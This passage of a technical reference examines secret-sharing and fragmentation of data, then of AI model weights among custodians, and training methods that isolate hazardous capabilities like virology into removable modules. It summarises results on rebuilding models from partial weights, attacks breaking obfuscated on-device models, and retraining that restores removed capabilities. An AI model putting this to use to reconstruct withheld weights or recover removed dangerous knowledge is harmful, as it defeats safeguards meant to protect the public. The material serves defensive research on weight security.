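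3. ZIP can't join Name because of c2, but no constraint forbids DoB and ZIP on their own, so it joins DoB.
4. Illness can't join Name because of c3, or DoB and ZIP because of c5, so it starts a third fragment.
5. Physician can't join the first two fragments either, because of c4 and c6. It joins Illness.

Here the result happens to be the best possible. Name conflicts with every other column, so it needs its own fragment. Constraint c5 prevents the other four columns from all sharing one fragment, so the split needs at least three fragments.

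In other cases the method may stop too early. With four columns, A to D, and constraints on A and B, on B and C, and on C and D, the fragmentation {A, D}, {B}, {C} is minimal, because merging any two of its fragments breaks a constraint. But {A, C}, {B, D} satisfies all three constraints with only two fragments. An extra fragment takes up some storage and makes some searches slower, but it does not weaken the protection, so the difficulty of finding the best fragmentation isn't a serious objection to the method.

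### When one column gives away another

The two conditions guarantee confidentiality only if the columns are independent of one another, which they seldom are in real tables. A data dependency is a relation in which some attributes fully or partly reveal the value of another. In *Fragmentation in presence of data dependencies* (2014), De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues showed how dependencies can undermine the protection of a fragmentation that meets both conditions.

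Their table has nine patients and three constraints. SSN is sensitive by itself, Name must not appear with Disease, and ZIP must not appear with Premium, the price of the patient's insurance. The owner publishes two fragments:

{Birth, ZIP, Disease} and {Insurance, Premium, Treatment}.

Neither fragment contains all the attributes of any constraint, and the two have no attributes in common. But a patient's treatment usually reveals the disease. One row of the second fragment contains a premium of 200 and treatment with nitroglycerin, which is paired with stroke in this table. The first fragment has only one stroke patient, born on 11 July 1960 and living in ZIP code 94123. A reader who links the two rows learns that this patient pays a premium of 200, which is the kind of association the third constraint was meant to hide.

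The same method works for most of the table. Five of the nine patients have a disease that nobody else has, so their rows match one to one. Two others both have silicosis, and a reader can't tell which row belongs to whom, but both pay a premium of 100, so the reader still learns what each pays. Only the last two keep some privacy, since they share a disease and pay different premiums.

De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues distinguish three ways in which dependencies can break a fragmentation, and all three occur in this small example. First, a single fragment can expose protected information by itself. Date of birth and ZIP code can reveal a name, so a reader of the first fragment may learn names along with diseases. Second, a column in one fragment can be derived from a column in the other, as in the link just described. Third, a reader may be able to derive the same missing column from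 both fragments and use it to match rows. Neither fragment lists the patients' jobs, but silicosis suggests a miner, and so may the combination of industry insurance and a low premium. Dependencies also form chains, as when a treatment reveals a disease and the disease reveals a job.

Adding more constraints can prevent direct exposure, but not links between fragments. If treatment reveals disease, and names must not appear with diseases, the owner can add a constraint that keeps names apart from treatments. But a reader could still link a fragment containing treatments to one containing diseases. Constraints can't prevent this because they can only require that columns be kept apart. The owner has to put both columns in the same fragment or hide the treatments altogether.

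The remedy is to judge each fragment by everything a reader could derive from it. Start with the fragment's columns, add any column that they reveal, then any column that the enlarged set reveals, and continue until there is nothing more to add. The result is called the closure of the fragment. In the example, the closures are

{Birth, ZIP, Disease, Name, Job} and {Insurance, Premium, Treatment, Disease, Job}.

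The owner then applies the two original conditions to the closures instead of the fragments. The closures fail both conditions, because the first closure contains Name and Disease, and the two closures have Disease and Job in common.

De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues use a constraint solver to find a fragmentation that meets the confidentiality constraints. A constraint solver is a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. Here it assigns each column a fragment number, or 0 if no fragment contains the column. The owner lists the views that must remain available, such as treatments together with premiums, because otherwise the solver could satisfy every confidentiality constraint by hiding everything. The solver tries one fragment, then two, and so on.

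Computing closures repeatedly would be slow, so they prove a shortcut. If any correct fragmentation exists, there is also one in which every fragment equals its own closure, so it is enough to search for fragmentations of that kind. In these, any fragment that contains all the columns on the revealing side of a dependency also contains the revealed column.

For the nine patients the solver returns

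{Name, Insurance} and {Job, Premium, Disease, Treatment},

with SSN, date of birth and ZIP code left out. In tests on randomly generated problems, the solver needed less than five seconds for 2,000 columns with 500 confidentiality constraints, 250 required views and 200 dependencies. The problem is still NP-hard in theory, but computing time would hardly stop anyone in practice.

The constraints could fail to protect the data if the list of dependencies is incomplete. The example includes a rule that insurance type and premium together reveal a job, but no rule that a job reveals insurance type. In the table, only the two miners and the carpenter have industry insurance. Someone who reads both of the solver's fragments could fairly easily guess that these workers have industry insurance, and use that guess to connect the fragments. Andrew, Bob and Greg are the three patients with industry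 insurance, and the three industrial workers have two cases of silicosis and one broken leg between them. As far as this reader can tell, Andrew's chance of having silicosis has risen from two in nine to two in three.

The hospital table from 2007 has a similar flaw. Ciriani and colleagues included c5 and c6 because date of birth and ZIP code can reveal a name. If they can, the closure of {DoB, ZIP} contains Name, which breaks c1 and c2 and links the {DoB, ZIP} fragment to {Name}. The illnesses are still in a separate fragment, so the damage is limited. An owner who listed the dependency could switch to {Name}, {ZIP} and {DoB, Illness, Physician}, which satisfies all seven constraints even with the dependency taken into account. But dates of birth would then be in the same fragment as illnesses, and anyone who knew Dooley's date of birth could look up Dooley's illness.

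De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues count any relation that reduces a reader's uncertainty as a dependency, and they treat each one as if it applied to every row. Taken literally, that would include almost everything in a medical table, since age, job, address and illness are all statistically related. Each listed dependency forces the solver to hide more columns or put more of them together, and with enough dependencies, no fragmentation satisfies the constraints. The owner therefore has to decide which relations are weak enough to ignore, without a mathematical rule for doing so.

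### What a reader cannot deduce

Fragmentation can still guarantee some confidentiality, as Biskup, Preuß and Wiese (2011) proved in *On the Inference-Proofness of Database Fragmentation Satisfying Confidentiality Constraints* for a simpler setting without encryption. The owner keeps one fragment and stores the other on an outside server. In a slightly altered version of the hospital table, the owner keeps SSN, Name and DoB, and the server gets ZIP, Illness and the doctor's name.

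Biskup and colleagues prove that an attacker can't deduce any combination of values that a constraint protects, even if the attacker knows everything on the server, the full list of columns, how the owner split them and the constraints the owner is trying to satisfy. In their proof, the attacker also knows general rules that the table obeys, such as that two rows with the same SSN always have the same name.

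The proof constructs a second table that the attacker can't rule out. Suppose the secret is that Ripley has obesity. The constraint on Name and Illness keeps at least one of those columns off the server, and in this example it is Name. The proof replaces every name in the full table with a new one, never giving two different names the same replacement and never using "Ripley". The part on the server doesn't change, since it contains no names. The general rules still hold, because they only concern which values within a column are equal and which rows must exist, and a one-to-one replacement preserves both. In the new table, nobody called Ripley has obesity. The attacker can't tell which table is real, and so can't be certain of the secret.

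The proof covers attackers who know general rules of the kind a database designer writes down, but the protection can fail if they also know facts about particular people. Biskup and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that Ripley is Warren's only patient in ZIP code 94139. That fact has nothing to do with illness and could be common knowledge in a small town. The server has exactly one row with 94139 and Warren, and that row lists obesity as the illness, so the attacker learns that Ripley has obesity. Renaming the patients no longer helps, because the attacker knows something about Ripley in particular.

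It also assumes an unlimited supply of possible values. That is harmless for names, but not for a column with only two values, such as a blood test result. Suppose the result is the only hidden column and the server has two otherwise identical rows for Ripley. A table in this theory never contains the same row twice, so the two results must differ, and one of them must be positive.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees less than the perfect secrecy of Shamir's scheme. It rules out certainty, but not a confident guess. If 99 of the 100 patients on the server had obesity, an attacker who knew that Ripley was one of the 100 could be 99 per cent sure that Ripley had it, and the theorem would still hold. Biskup and colleagues also let the attacker learn that a combination does not occur. For example, if nobody on the server has diabetes, the attacker can conclude that Ripley doesn't have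 it.

The theorem covers an attacker who sees one fragment while the owner keeps the other. Similar proofs exist for two separate servers with encrypted columns, and they also assume limits on what the attacker knows beforehand. Neither result covers someone who can read all the fragments, as the provider can in the design of Ciriani and colleagues. Such a reader can at least compare totals across fragments. If every row in {Illness, Physician} said "obesity", the list of names in the other fragment would reveal everyone's illness, even though the fragments share no column and no dependency connects them.

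### Conditions for using the method

Confidentiality constraints require data divided into attributes with known meanings. "Illness" means the same thing in every row, so a single constraint protects every current and future patient. Free text is harder to protect because one sentence in a doctor's letter may contain a name, an address and a diagnosis. A neural network's weights have no labelled attributes, so this kind of constraint can't be written for them.

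The owner then has to list the sensitive combinations, and the method doesn't check whether the list is complete. If the hospital forgot c3, the procedure could put names and illnesses in the same fragment and the result would still count as correct. The owner also has to foresee which outside information a reader might have, as the hospital did when it included c5 and c6. New information, such as a register published later, can make the list inadequate, and the owner can't take back fragments that people have already copied.

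The owner must also know the dependencies between columns, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. A hospital's staff can say which combinations of columns would embarrass a patient, but they are less likely to know every way one column predicts another. A reader with good statistical tools may find relations in the published fragments that the owner never noticed.

Where readable fragments can be joined, their holders must not collude. In the two-server design, the two providers together can rebuild the table by matching the shared row numbers. Fragments without shared row numbers withstand collusion better, but only if no dependency links them and no colluding holder has the decryption key. Unlike a k-of-n rule, these arrangements don't set a general limit on how many holders can safely collude, because safety depends on which fragments those holders have.

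## How much of a model does part of its weights give away?

A developer could replace random-looking shares with readable fragments, giving each custodian some of the model's layers, much as the hospital put different columns in different fragments. The main advantage is that a custodian can compute with a readable fragment. But the custodian may also be able to do a lot with it alone, and the database rules are a poor guide to how much.

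### The database rules applied to weights

The hospital's constraints refer to columns by name, but weights have only positions, and those positions have no fixed meaning. A developer could reorder the neurons in a layer (the small units whose outputs feed the next table of weights), reorder the neighbouring tables to match, and get a model that gives the same answers.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured which neurons matter for which kind of text in six mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each of nine groups of text, sorted by subject and format, they picked out the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same group produced sets that overlapped by 58 to 74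 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for different groups, so neurons do specialise. But on average only 28 to 40 per cent of a group's top neurons appeared in no other group's set, and they were spread over experts that also served other subjects. Withholding all the neurons that matter for medicine would probably also remove part of what the model needs for code or conversation.

In a database, the rule that no column may appear in two fragments stops readers from matching the rows of one fragment with those of another. The rule is easy to satisfy with weights, but it achieves very little there. Two custodians with different layers can combine them without matching anything, because they know from the architecture where each layer goes.

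Dependencies between weights are the worst problem. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the weights in one layer suit those in the next. Someone who holds some of the weights can train further to find values that work in place of the rest. In database terms, replacements for the missing weights are in the fragment's closure, meaning everything a reader could derive from it. This concept is useful only with a limit on computing power. Without one, even an empty fragment's closure contains a working model, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train one from scratch.

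### A constraint on capabilities

A constraint on weights therefore has to mention a capability and a budget instead of a list of columns. The following is a working definition made for this reference:

*No coalition outside the permitted set can produce a model that passes a given capability test, using what its members hold and no more than a given amount of computing.*

Suppose any three of five custodians may use a model that cost $78 million to train, the budget is $1 million, and the pass mark is the original model's own score. Under the constraint, recovering the model must then cost any two custodians more than 1.3 per cent of the training cost. A lower pass mark costs less to reach, so fragments that satisfy the constraint at a high pass mark can violate it at a lower one.

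With Shamir's shares, two custodians are no better off than an outsider. Their recovery cost is 100 per cent, and the constraint holds for any budget too small to train the model from scratch. With readable fragments, the recovery cost is somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent. It falls whenever someone finds a better way to retrain, so a split that is good enough this year may not be in three years.

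Experiments can refute such a constraint but can't prove it. Researchers who rebuild a model from half its weights show that recovery costs at most what they spent. If they fail, they show only that one method failed on one budget, while the constraint covers every method a coalition might try. Most of the evidence also comes from pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. They want the remaining weights to work well, whereas an owner who splits a model wants a partial set of weights to work badly.

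### Splitting each weight by its bits

A developer could divide every single weight. Take a weight of 0.37, stored as a 16-bit integer on a scale from −1 to 1. The scale has 65,536 steps, and the weight falls on step

(0.37 + 1) ÷ 2 × 65,536 ≈ 44,892, or 1010 1111 0101 1100 in binary.

Suppose a 16-bit weight is split into four 4-bit pieces, and the four custodians receive the numbers 10, 15, 5 and 12. The first piece shows which of sixteen equal intervals between −1 and 1 contains the weight. Each interval is 0.125 wide, so interval 10, counting from zero, runs from 0.25 to 0.375. The custodian with the first piece doesn't know the exact weight but can use the midpoint, 0.3125. Doing the same for every other weight in the file produces a coarsely quantised model a quarter of the size of the original file.

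The other custodians learn much less. The last piece, 12, fits 4,096 places spread evenly along the scale, so its holder can tell almost nothing about the weight's size. The second piece, 15, leaves sixteen narrow intervals where the weight could lie. But weights tend to cluster around zero. If nearly all of them lay between −0.125 and 0.125, the leading piece would almost always be 7 or 8, and the second custodian could narrow the sixteen possibilities to two. How much each piece reveals therefore depends on how well the scale fits the weights.

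Engineers already use this nesting to serve a model at several precisions from one file. As *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) explains, the leading two bits of a 4-bit integer are a 2-bit version of it, and the leading four bits of an 8-bit integer are a 4-bit version. *MatGPTQ* (2026) compared ways of turning the leading bits back into weights and got the lowest error by using the middle of each interval, as in the example. *SliceMoE* (2025) reports severe degradation when the weights are truncated but the stored zero point, the integer that stands for zero, is not. With both truncated, the low-bit model worked at least as well as an ordinary one. A custodian could easily truncate both.

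A model can be recovered from fewer than 4 bits per weight. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed the small model Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on about a billion tokens. The original training used 7 trillion, about seven thousand times as many. The recovered model lost only 1.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than chance, so the information that survived compression was the reason so little retraining was enough.

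Brown and colleagues used the complete model to choose how to compress it, which a custodian with one piece of each weight couldn't do. The model was also tiny by frontier standards, though their measurements on other models suggest that larger ones may be easier to compress. Their analysis of theft assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it, but their compression result suggests that an owner shouldn't rely on this when the weights are split by bits.

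### Splitting by layers

Dividing a model by layers is simpler, and models tolerate the loss of some layers surprisingly well. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites several works in which models kept over 80 per cent of their accuracy after losing 20 to 25 per cent of their layers, including *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024).

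Those results come from multiple-choice tests. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and three other small models, then retrained the remainder on answers written by the complete model. Llama recovered about 90 per cent of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write something, such as a program or a worked solution.

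They also tried a more favourable set-up, retraining all the remaining weights on practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. This raised Llama's score on GSM8K's test questions from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the complete model. Mistral-7B reached 11.3 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent for its complete version. Some of the errors were very basic, such as when one pruned model set up a problem correctly but then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364.

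Custodians with the same number of layers could hold fragments of very different value, because layers contribute to different abilities. According to *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), the early layers matter most for retrieving information, and the middle and later ones for reasoning and writing text.

Judging a fragment's worth requires comparing its holder with someone who starts from scratch. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B with half of its 32 layers removed. Removing the layers cut the model's average score on eight multiple-choice tests from 74.0 to 35.4 per cent, about what guessing would give. Retraining the remaining layers on 10 billion tokens raised it to 61.9 per cent. A model of the same reduced size trained from random weights scored 49.8 per cent after 10 billion tokens and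 60.7 per cent after 50 billion. Starting with half the layers therefore saved more than four fifths of the training needed to reach 61.9 per cent.

The head start shrank as training went on. After 500 billion tokens, the model with inherited layers scored 69.2 and the one without scored 67.3. These tests are also fairly easy. Meta trained the original on some 15 trillion tokens, yet the model without inherited layers came within seven points of it using about 3 per cent as much data. An owner who set the pass mark at that level would be protecting a model that others can train cheaply without any of its weights.

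Xu and colleagues also tried smaller fragments of a version of the model that they had trained themselves on 200 billion tokens, retraining each fragment on 50 billion more. The advantage over random numbers was 3.7 points with 16 layers, 1.2 with 8, and 0.7 with 4, and there was no advantage with 2. If five custodians divided the 32 layers equally, each would hold six or seven, which on these figures would give an advantage of about one point. Three custodians who pooled their layers would have more than half of them.

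That is rather reassuring about a single custodian, but Xu and colleagues only trained a smaller model from the remaining layers. They did not try to rebuild the missing ones, which a coalition with a large budget might do.

Withholding individual weights protects a model less than withholding whole layers. When Xu and colleagues removed half of the individual weights instead of half of the layers, the score was still 67.0 per cent before any retraining. They used Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its usual input. When they made Wanda keep exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, the score dropped to 55.3. Both rules kept half of the weights, but the second left less freedom to choose which ones. A custodian cannot choose at all, because the owner decides which weights go into the fragment.

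### Brief retraining

Nvidia's Minitron models show that retraining what remains of a pruned model can take far less data than training a new one. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes cutting a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and to 4 billion, and retraining each smaller model on 94 billion tokens. The 8-billion version needed one fortieth of the tokens used to train an earlier Nvidia model of the same size. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, puts Minitron's data requirement at under 3 per cent of the original pretraining data.

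However, the engineers used the complete model as a teacher, training the pruned model to match its outputs (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). Someone with only a fragment would have no teacher, though if the custodians offered the complete model as a service, its answers could partly substitute for one. Xu and colleagues retrained on ordinary text without a teacher, so their results better indicate what a custodian could do alone.

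Some abilities seem hard to recover even with a teacher. Shrestha and colleagues tested a published Minitron model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9 per cent of the GSM8K questions, about half the unpruned model's score, and still did badly at simple arithmetic. They treat this as only suggestive evidence, because Minitron's developers reported stronger results after extra training stages that the published model had not gone through.

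Other models recover even when cutting them seems to have destroyed them. Xu and colleagues removed half of a model they had trained on 200 billion tokens by narrowing every layer. Immediately afterwards, its average score was 33.5 per cent, no better than guessing, and its predictions of the next word were almost useless. An owner who tested that fragment on the day of the split would have judged it worthless. After 50 billion tokens of further training, it scored 66.3 per cent, compared with 68.6 for the complete model and 59.9 for a model of the same reduced size trained from random weights.

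### Splitting by experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer could give each custodian some of the experts in every layer. To test how many experts a model can do without, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half of them from two large models without retraining. Their method, REAP, keeps the experts that contribute most strongly when the router picks them. They compared this with keeping the experts that the router picks most often.

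| Model | Experts kept | Writing code | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | All | 63.6% | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| | Half, chosen by REAP | 61.9% | 52.2% | 69.2% |
| | Half, the most used | 1.0% | 0% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2 | All | 63.1% | 55.4% | 78.0% |
| | Half, chosen by REAP | 62.4% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| | Half, the most used | 5.6% | 0% | 43.9% |

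Someone holding the half of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2's experts that REAP selected could fix software bugs as well as someone holding all of them, without any work to recover lost performance. Someone holding a fragment of the same size selected by the other method could fix none. The percentage of weights that a custodian holds is therefore a very poor measure of what the custodian can do.

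Which experts are best to keep also depends on the task. Lasby and colleagues used programming examples to decide which experts to keep for code. When they used general web text instead, code scores collapsed, in some cases to zero. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found the same sensitivity in smaller models. They replaced a quarter of the experts with constants, each set to the expert's average output. The models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 per cent of their GSM8K scores and at most 17 per cent of their code scores. Yet when they chose the experts using maths problems, OLMoE kept 97 per cent of its GSM8K score with half of its experts.

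Someone with the complete model can easily find the right experts. In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), five worked examples were enough to identify over 90 per cent of the experts that DeepSeek-R1 relies on for a subject. A custodian who receives half of the experts can't search the other half for better ones. But the owner could use the same technique to decide what to withhold, and might also try to train a model so that a dangerous capability ends up in one removable part.

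When the router picks a missing expert, the simplest remedy is to use its next-best choice among those that remain. This requires the router but nothing from the missing experts. The complete DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 67.2 per cent on Ali and colleagues' nine multiple-choice tests. With this remedy, it scored 61.2 with half of its experts and 51.8 with a quarter. OLMoE scored almost the same when complete, but fell to 51.5 with half of its experts and 42.9 with a quarter. Guessing would score about 39. A quarter of the experts may therefore be moderately useful or almost useless, depending on the model.

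### Cuts that ruin a model

Removing certain parts of a model can destroy its performance immediately. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few particular experts from DeepSeek-R1 reduced its average score on five difficult tests from 75.6 to 1.8 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 75.5 per cent.

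Removing more experts at random does more harm. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested models on medical material. Most deliberate ways of choosing which experts to remove preserved reliability with up to half of them gone, while random removal damaged it immediately. With 37.5 per cent of its experts removed at random, one model's output scored as well as the original's on the standard measures of wording but left out much of the important content.

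These results are closer to what custodians would face than the best pruning results. Engineers who prune a model search for the fragment that works best, while an owner would hand out fragments at random or look for the ones that work worst. Expert pruning also keeps the rest of the model, including the router and the tables that turn words into numbers. Custodians who held only some experts and none of these shared parts would find it harder to get a working model.

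Withholding only the super experts would be risky without a retraining test, because they are a small part of the model and someone with the rest might be able to train replacements. Xu and colleagues' narrowed model had also looked broken, but it recovered most of its ability.

Some evidence suggests that retraining can fail. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes protecting a model by withholding weights in the feed-forward parts of its layers, which process each token separately. The paper reports a test that replaced these weights in Llama-3-8B with random numbers and tried to relearn them from the original model's outputs. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. That made it unusable, but this was one attempt by people defending the scheme. A determined coalition would try more than one method, probably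 with more computing power.

### Models partly hidden in an enclave

Companies that run models on customers' devices have tried a similar idea. They keep the crucial part of the model in an enclave, a sealed region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read, and the rest on ordinary hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) explains that enclaves lack the memory and speed for a whole state-of-the-art language model, so early designs put only the most sensitive layers inside. Some of these designs left the weights outside the enclave fully readable. Later ones disguise those weights and correct the results inside the enclave.

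Methods of disguising weights have not held up well against attack. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes two attacks, ArrowMatch and LoRO, on designs that reorder and rescale the weights. Another design, ArrowCloak, added a further disguise to stop ArrowMatch, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that breaks ArrowCloak. *Understanding the Security Boundary* also presents a more general attack and new defences that are only a few months old.

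ArrowMatch and LoRO both compare the disguised weights with a public reference, such as an open model the protected one was derived from. A frontier model trained from scratch may have no closely related public model, so these attacks might not work on it. But the lack of a reference gives much less assurance than a proof would, and even less if the developer ever published an older or smaller version.

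### Fragments under a threshold rule

Readable fragments also work badly when any three of five custodians must be able to restore the model. At least three custodians must hold each expert, because if only two held it, the other three could not restore it. Suppose the owner divides the experts into ten equal groups and gives one to each of the ten possible trios of custodians. Each custodian belongs to six trios and so holds 60 per cent of the experts. Any two custodians together hold 90 per cent, lacking only the group given to the other three.

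The super experts offer a partial solution. If the model has at least ten of them, the owner could put one in each group, so that every pair of custodians lacks one. But each pair would then need to retrain only a tenth of the experts, because it would already have the other nine tenths.

The arrangement also wastes space. If the experts make up nearly all of a 2-terabyte model, each custodian stores about 1.2 terabytes, and together they store about 6 terabytes. Krawczyk's scheme needs only 3.3 terabytes in total for the same rule.

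The owner could avoid the duplication by requiring all five custodians and giving each a different fifth of the weights. Any four would then hold 80 per cent. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, six models kept 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance with 75 per cent of the neurons in their experts, although the researchers chose which neurons to keep. No custodian would have a copy of another's fragment, so if one fragment were lost, the owner would have to repair the model from the other four, just as a thief who had stolen only those four would.

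## Can a dangerous capability be kept in one separable part of a model?

The fragments in the previous section all came from models that were not trained to be split. A developer could instead train a model so that one dangerous capability, such as expert virology, ends up in a small detachable module. The rest of the model, the base, would still write code and translate letters.

Association constraints, which were developed for databases, would then apply to models too. Like the hospital's names and illnesses, the two parts would be sensitive only together, because a base without virology is harmless and a module that can't form a sentence without its base is of little use alone. The developer can satisfy the constraint by giving the two parts to different custodians. As with columns, this fails if one part reveals the other, so retraining the base until it regains the capability must cost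 more than the budget in the constraint.

Anthropic already offers two levels of access to one model without keeping the restricted capabilities in a separate module. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a less capable model answers some of the questions put to Fable 5, the public version. Mythos 5, which is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have those of Mythos 5 too.

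### A base trained without the material

The most direct way to get a harmless base is to leave the sensitive text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more of those terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing, and they found no loss of ability outside biology.

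Once engineers remove a detachable module, the capability should be as hard to restore as it is in a model that never trained on the relevant material. But filtering the training data alone leaves the developer with no module to store, and every combination of permitted capabilities needs its own training run.

### Steering updates into reserved weights

During training, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the current text. This number is the weight's gradient, and training moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

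new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient.

In ordinary training the mask is always 1. Setting it to 0 for certain weights on certain texts prevents those texts from changing those weights. A passage on viruses can thus be made to change only the weights reserved for virology.

*Gradient Routing*, by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), introduced the general idea. They added neurons to some layers of a small model, trained it so that chosen words mainly changed the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons. In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed the training on 20 words, such as "virus" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of virology text, so the model needed some further training to repair the damage.

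Part of the trouble was that their masks blocked signals on the way back through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compute all the gradients normally and only then discard the unwanted ones. They call this selective gradient masking, and it works as follows:

1. In every layer, reserve 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another.
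2. On text labelled as biology, run the whole model but update only the reserved weights.
3. On text labelled as harmless, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On text without a definite label, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero. A developer who wanted to keep the capability would copy them to a separate file first.

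The experiment used a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After the removal, the model predicted general articles as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computing. The equivalent reduction was 38 per cent for articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 99 per cent for articles on biology.

Even with the reserved weights in place, the model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computing. Custodians would gain little by locking away such a module. With looser masking, the model matched an ordinary one trained with 30 per cent less computing, and removing the reserved weights still reduced it to the level of one trained with 88 per cent less.

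Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a successor with several modules, called GRAM. Each layer has a full-sized core and four modules a tenth as wide, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Labels on the training text decide which module runs:

1. On virology text, the core and the virology module run together. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only half the time, at random.
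2. On ordinary text, the core runs alone four times out of five. Otherwise a random module runs with it, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
3. After training, engineers attach the modules a user may have and leave out the others.

The first step deliberately updates the core, which lets some knowledge of the removed topics leak into it. In a small model trained on children's stories, blocking these updates entirely made both the core and the modules worse. Allowing them every time left the core nearly as good at the removed topics as an ordinary model.

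In their main test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens from each special domain. This single model scored close to five separately filtered models on both the retained and the removed domains, using a fifth of their training compute. On ordinary text, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on everything. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

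### Adapters on a filtered base

An adapter is a small set of added weights that corrects a finished model without changing its original weights. If W is one of the model's tables, the adapted model uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are thin tables. In the 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 = 10.24 million weights. B is 1,600 × 128 and A is 128 × 6,400, so the adapter has only 1.02 million weights, about a tenth as many.

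Roland and colleagues trained a base model on ordinary text only, froze its weights, and then trained one adapter for each domain on a mixture of sensitive and ordinary text. Because the base is frozen, it automatically meets the standard of a filtered model, as long as the filter caught all the sensitive text. In the main test, adapters did about as well as GRAM. However, adapters interfered with one another when several were switched on at once, while GRAM's modules worked as well together as they did singly.

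### Moving a capability out of a finished model

The methods so far require training a new model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, work with finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, has five steps:

1. Count how often the router sends hazardous text and ordinary text to each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference.
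2. Scale down the eight originals, which weakens the hazardous knowledge in them.
3. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, ordinary text changes only the old experts, and the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies.
4. Cut out the copies and store them.
5. Clean up the base with RMU, an older method that trains a model to produce meaningless internal numbers when it processes hazardous text.

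They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B, a model with 35 billion parameters, originally scored 83.2 per cent. The cleaned base scored 32.4 per cent, and reattaching the stored experts raised the score to 80.8. No other result here comes as close to a working association constraint in a large model. The cleaned base also lost some general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2, mostly because of biology and health questions. Other losses were occasionally much larger. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from another model lowered its score on school-level maths from 71.4 to 53.6.

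Without the cleanup in the last step, the Qwen base still scored 62.9 per cent on WMDP-Bio. Much of the hazardous knowledge had stayed in the old experts and in parts of the model that the third step does not change.

### How easily the capability comes back

As with pruned models, a low score at first says little about recovery cost, so researchers retrain the base and watch what returns.

| How the base was made | Parameters | Retraining | Result |
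|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens on biological threats | Substantial resistance throughout |
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | 0.7 billion | General repair, then two virology documents | Most of the added error on virology text gone |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens of biology | Full recovery |
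| GRAM or adapters (Roland and colleagues) | 800 million | 0.5 million tokens per domain | About as little recovery as with filtering |
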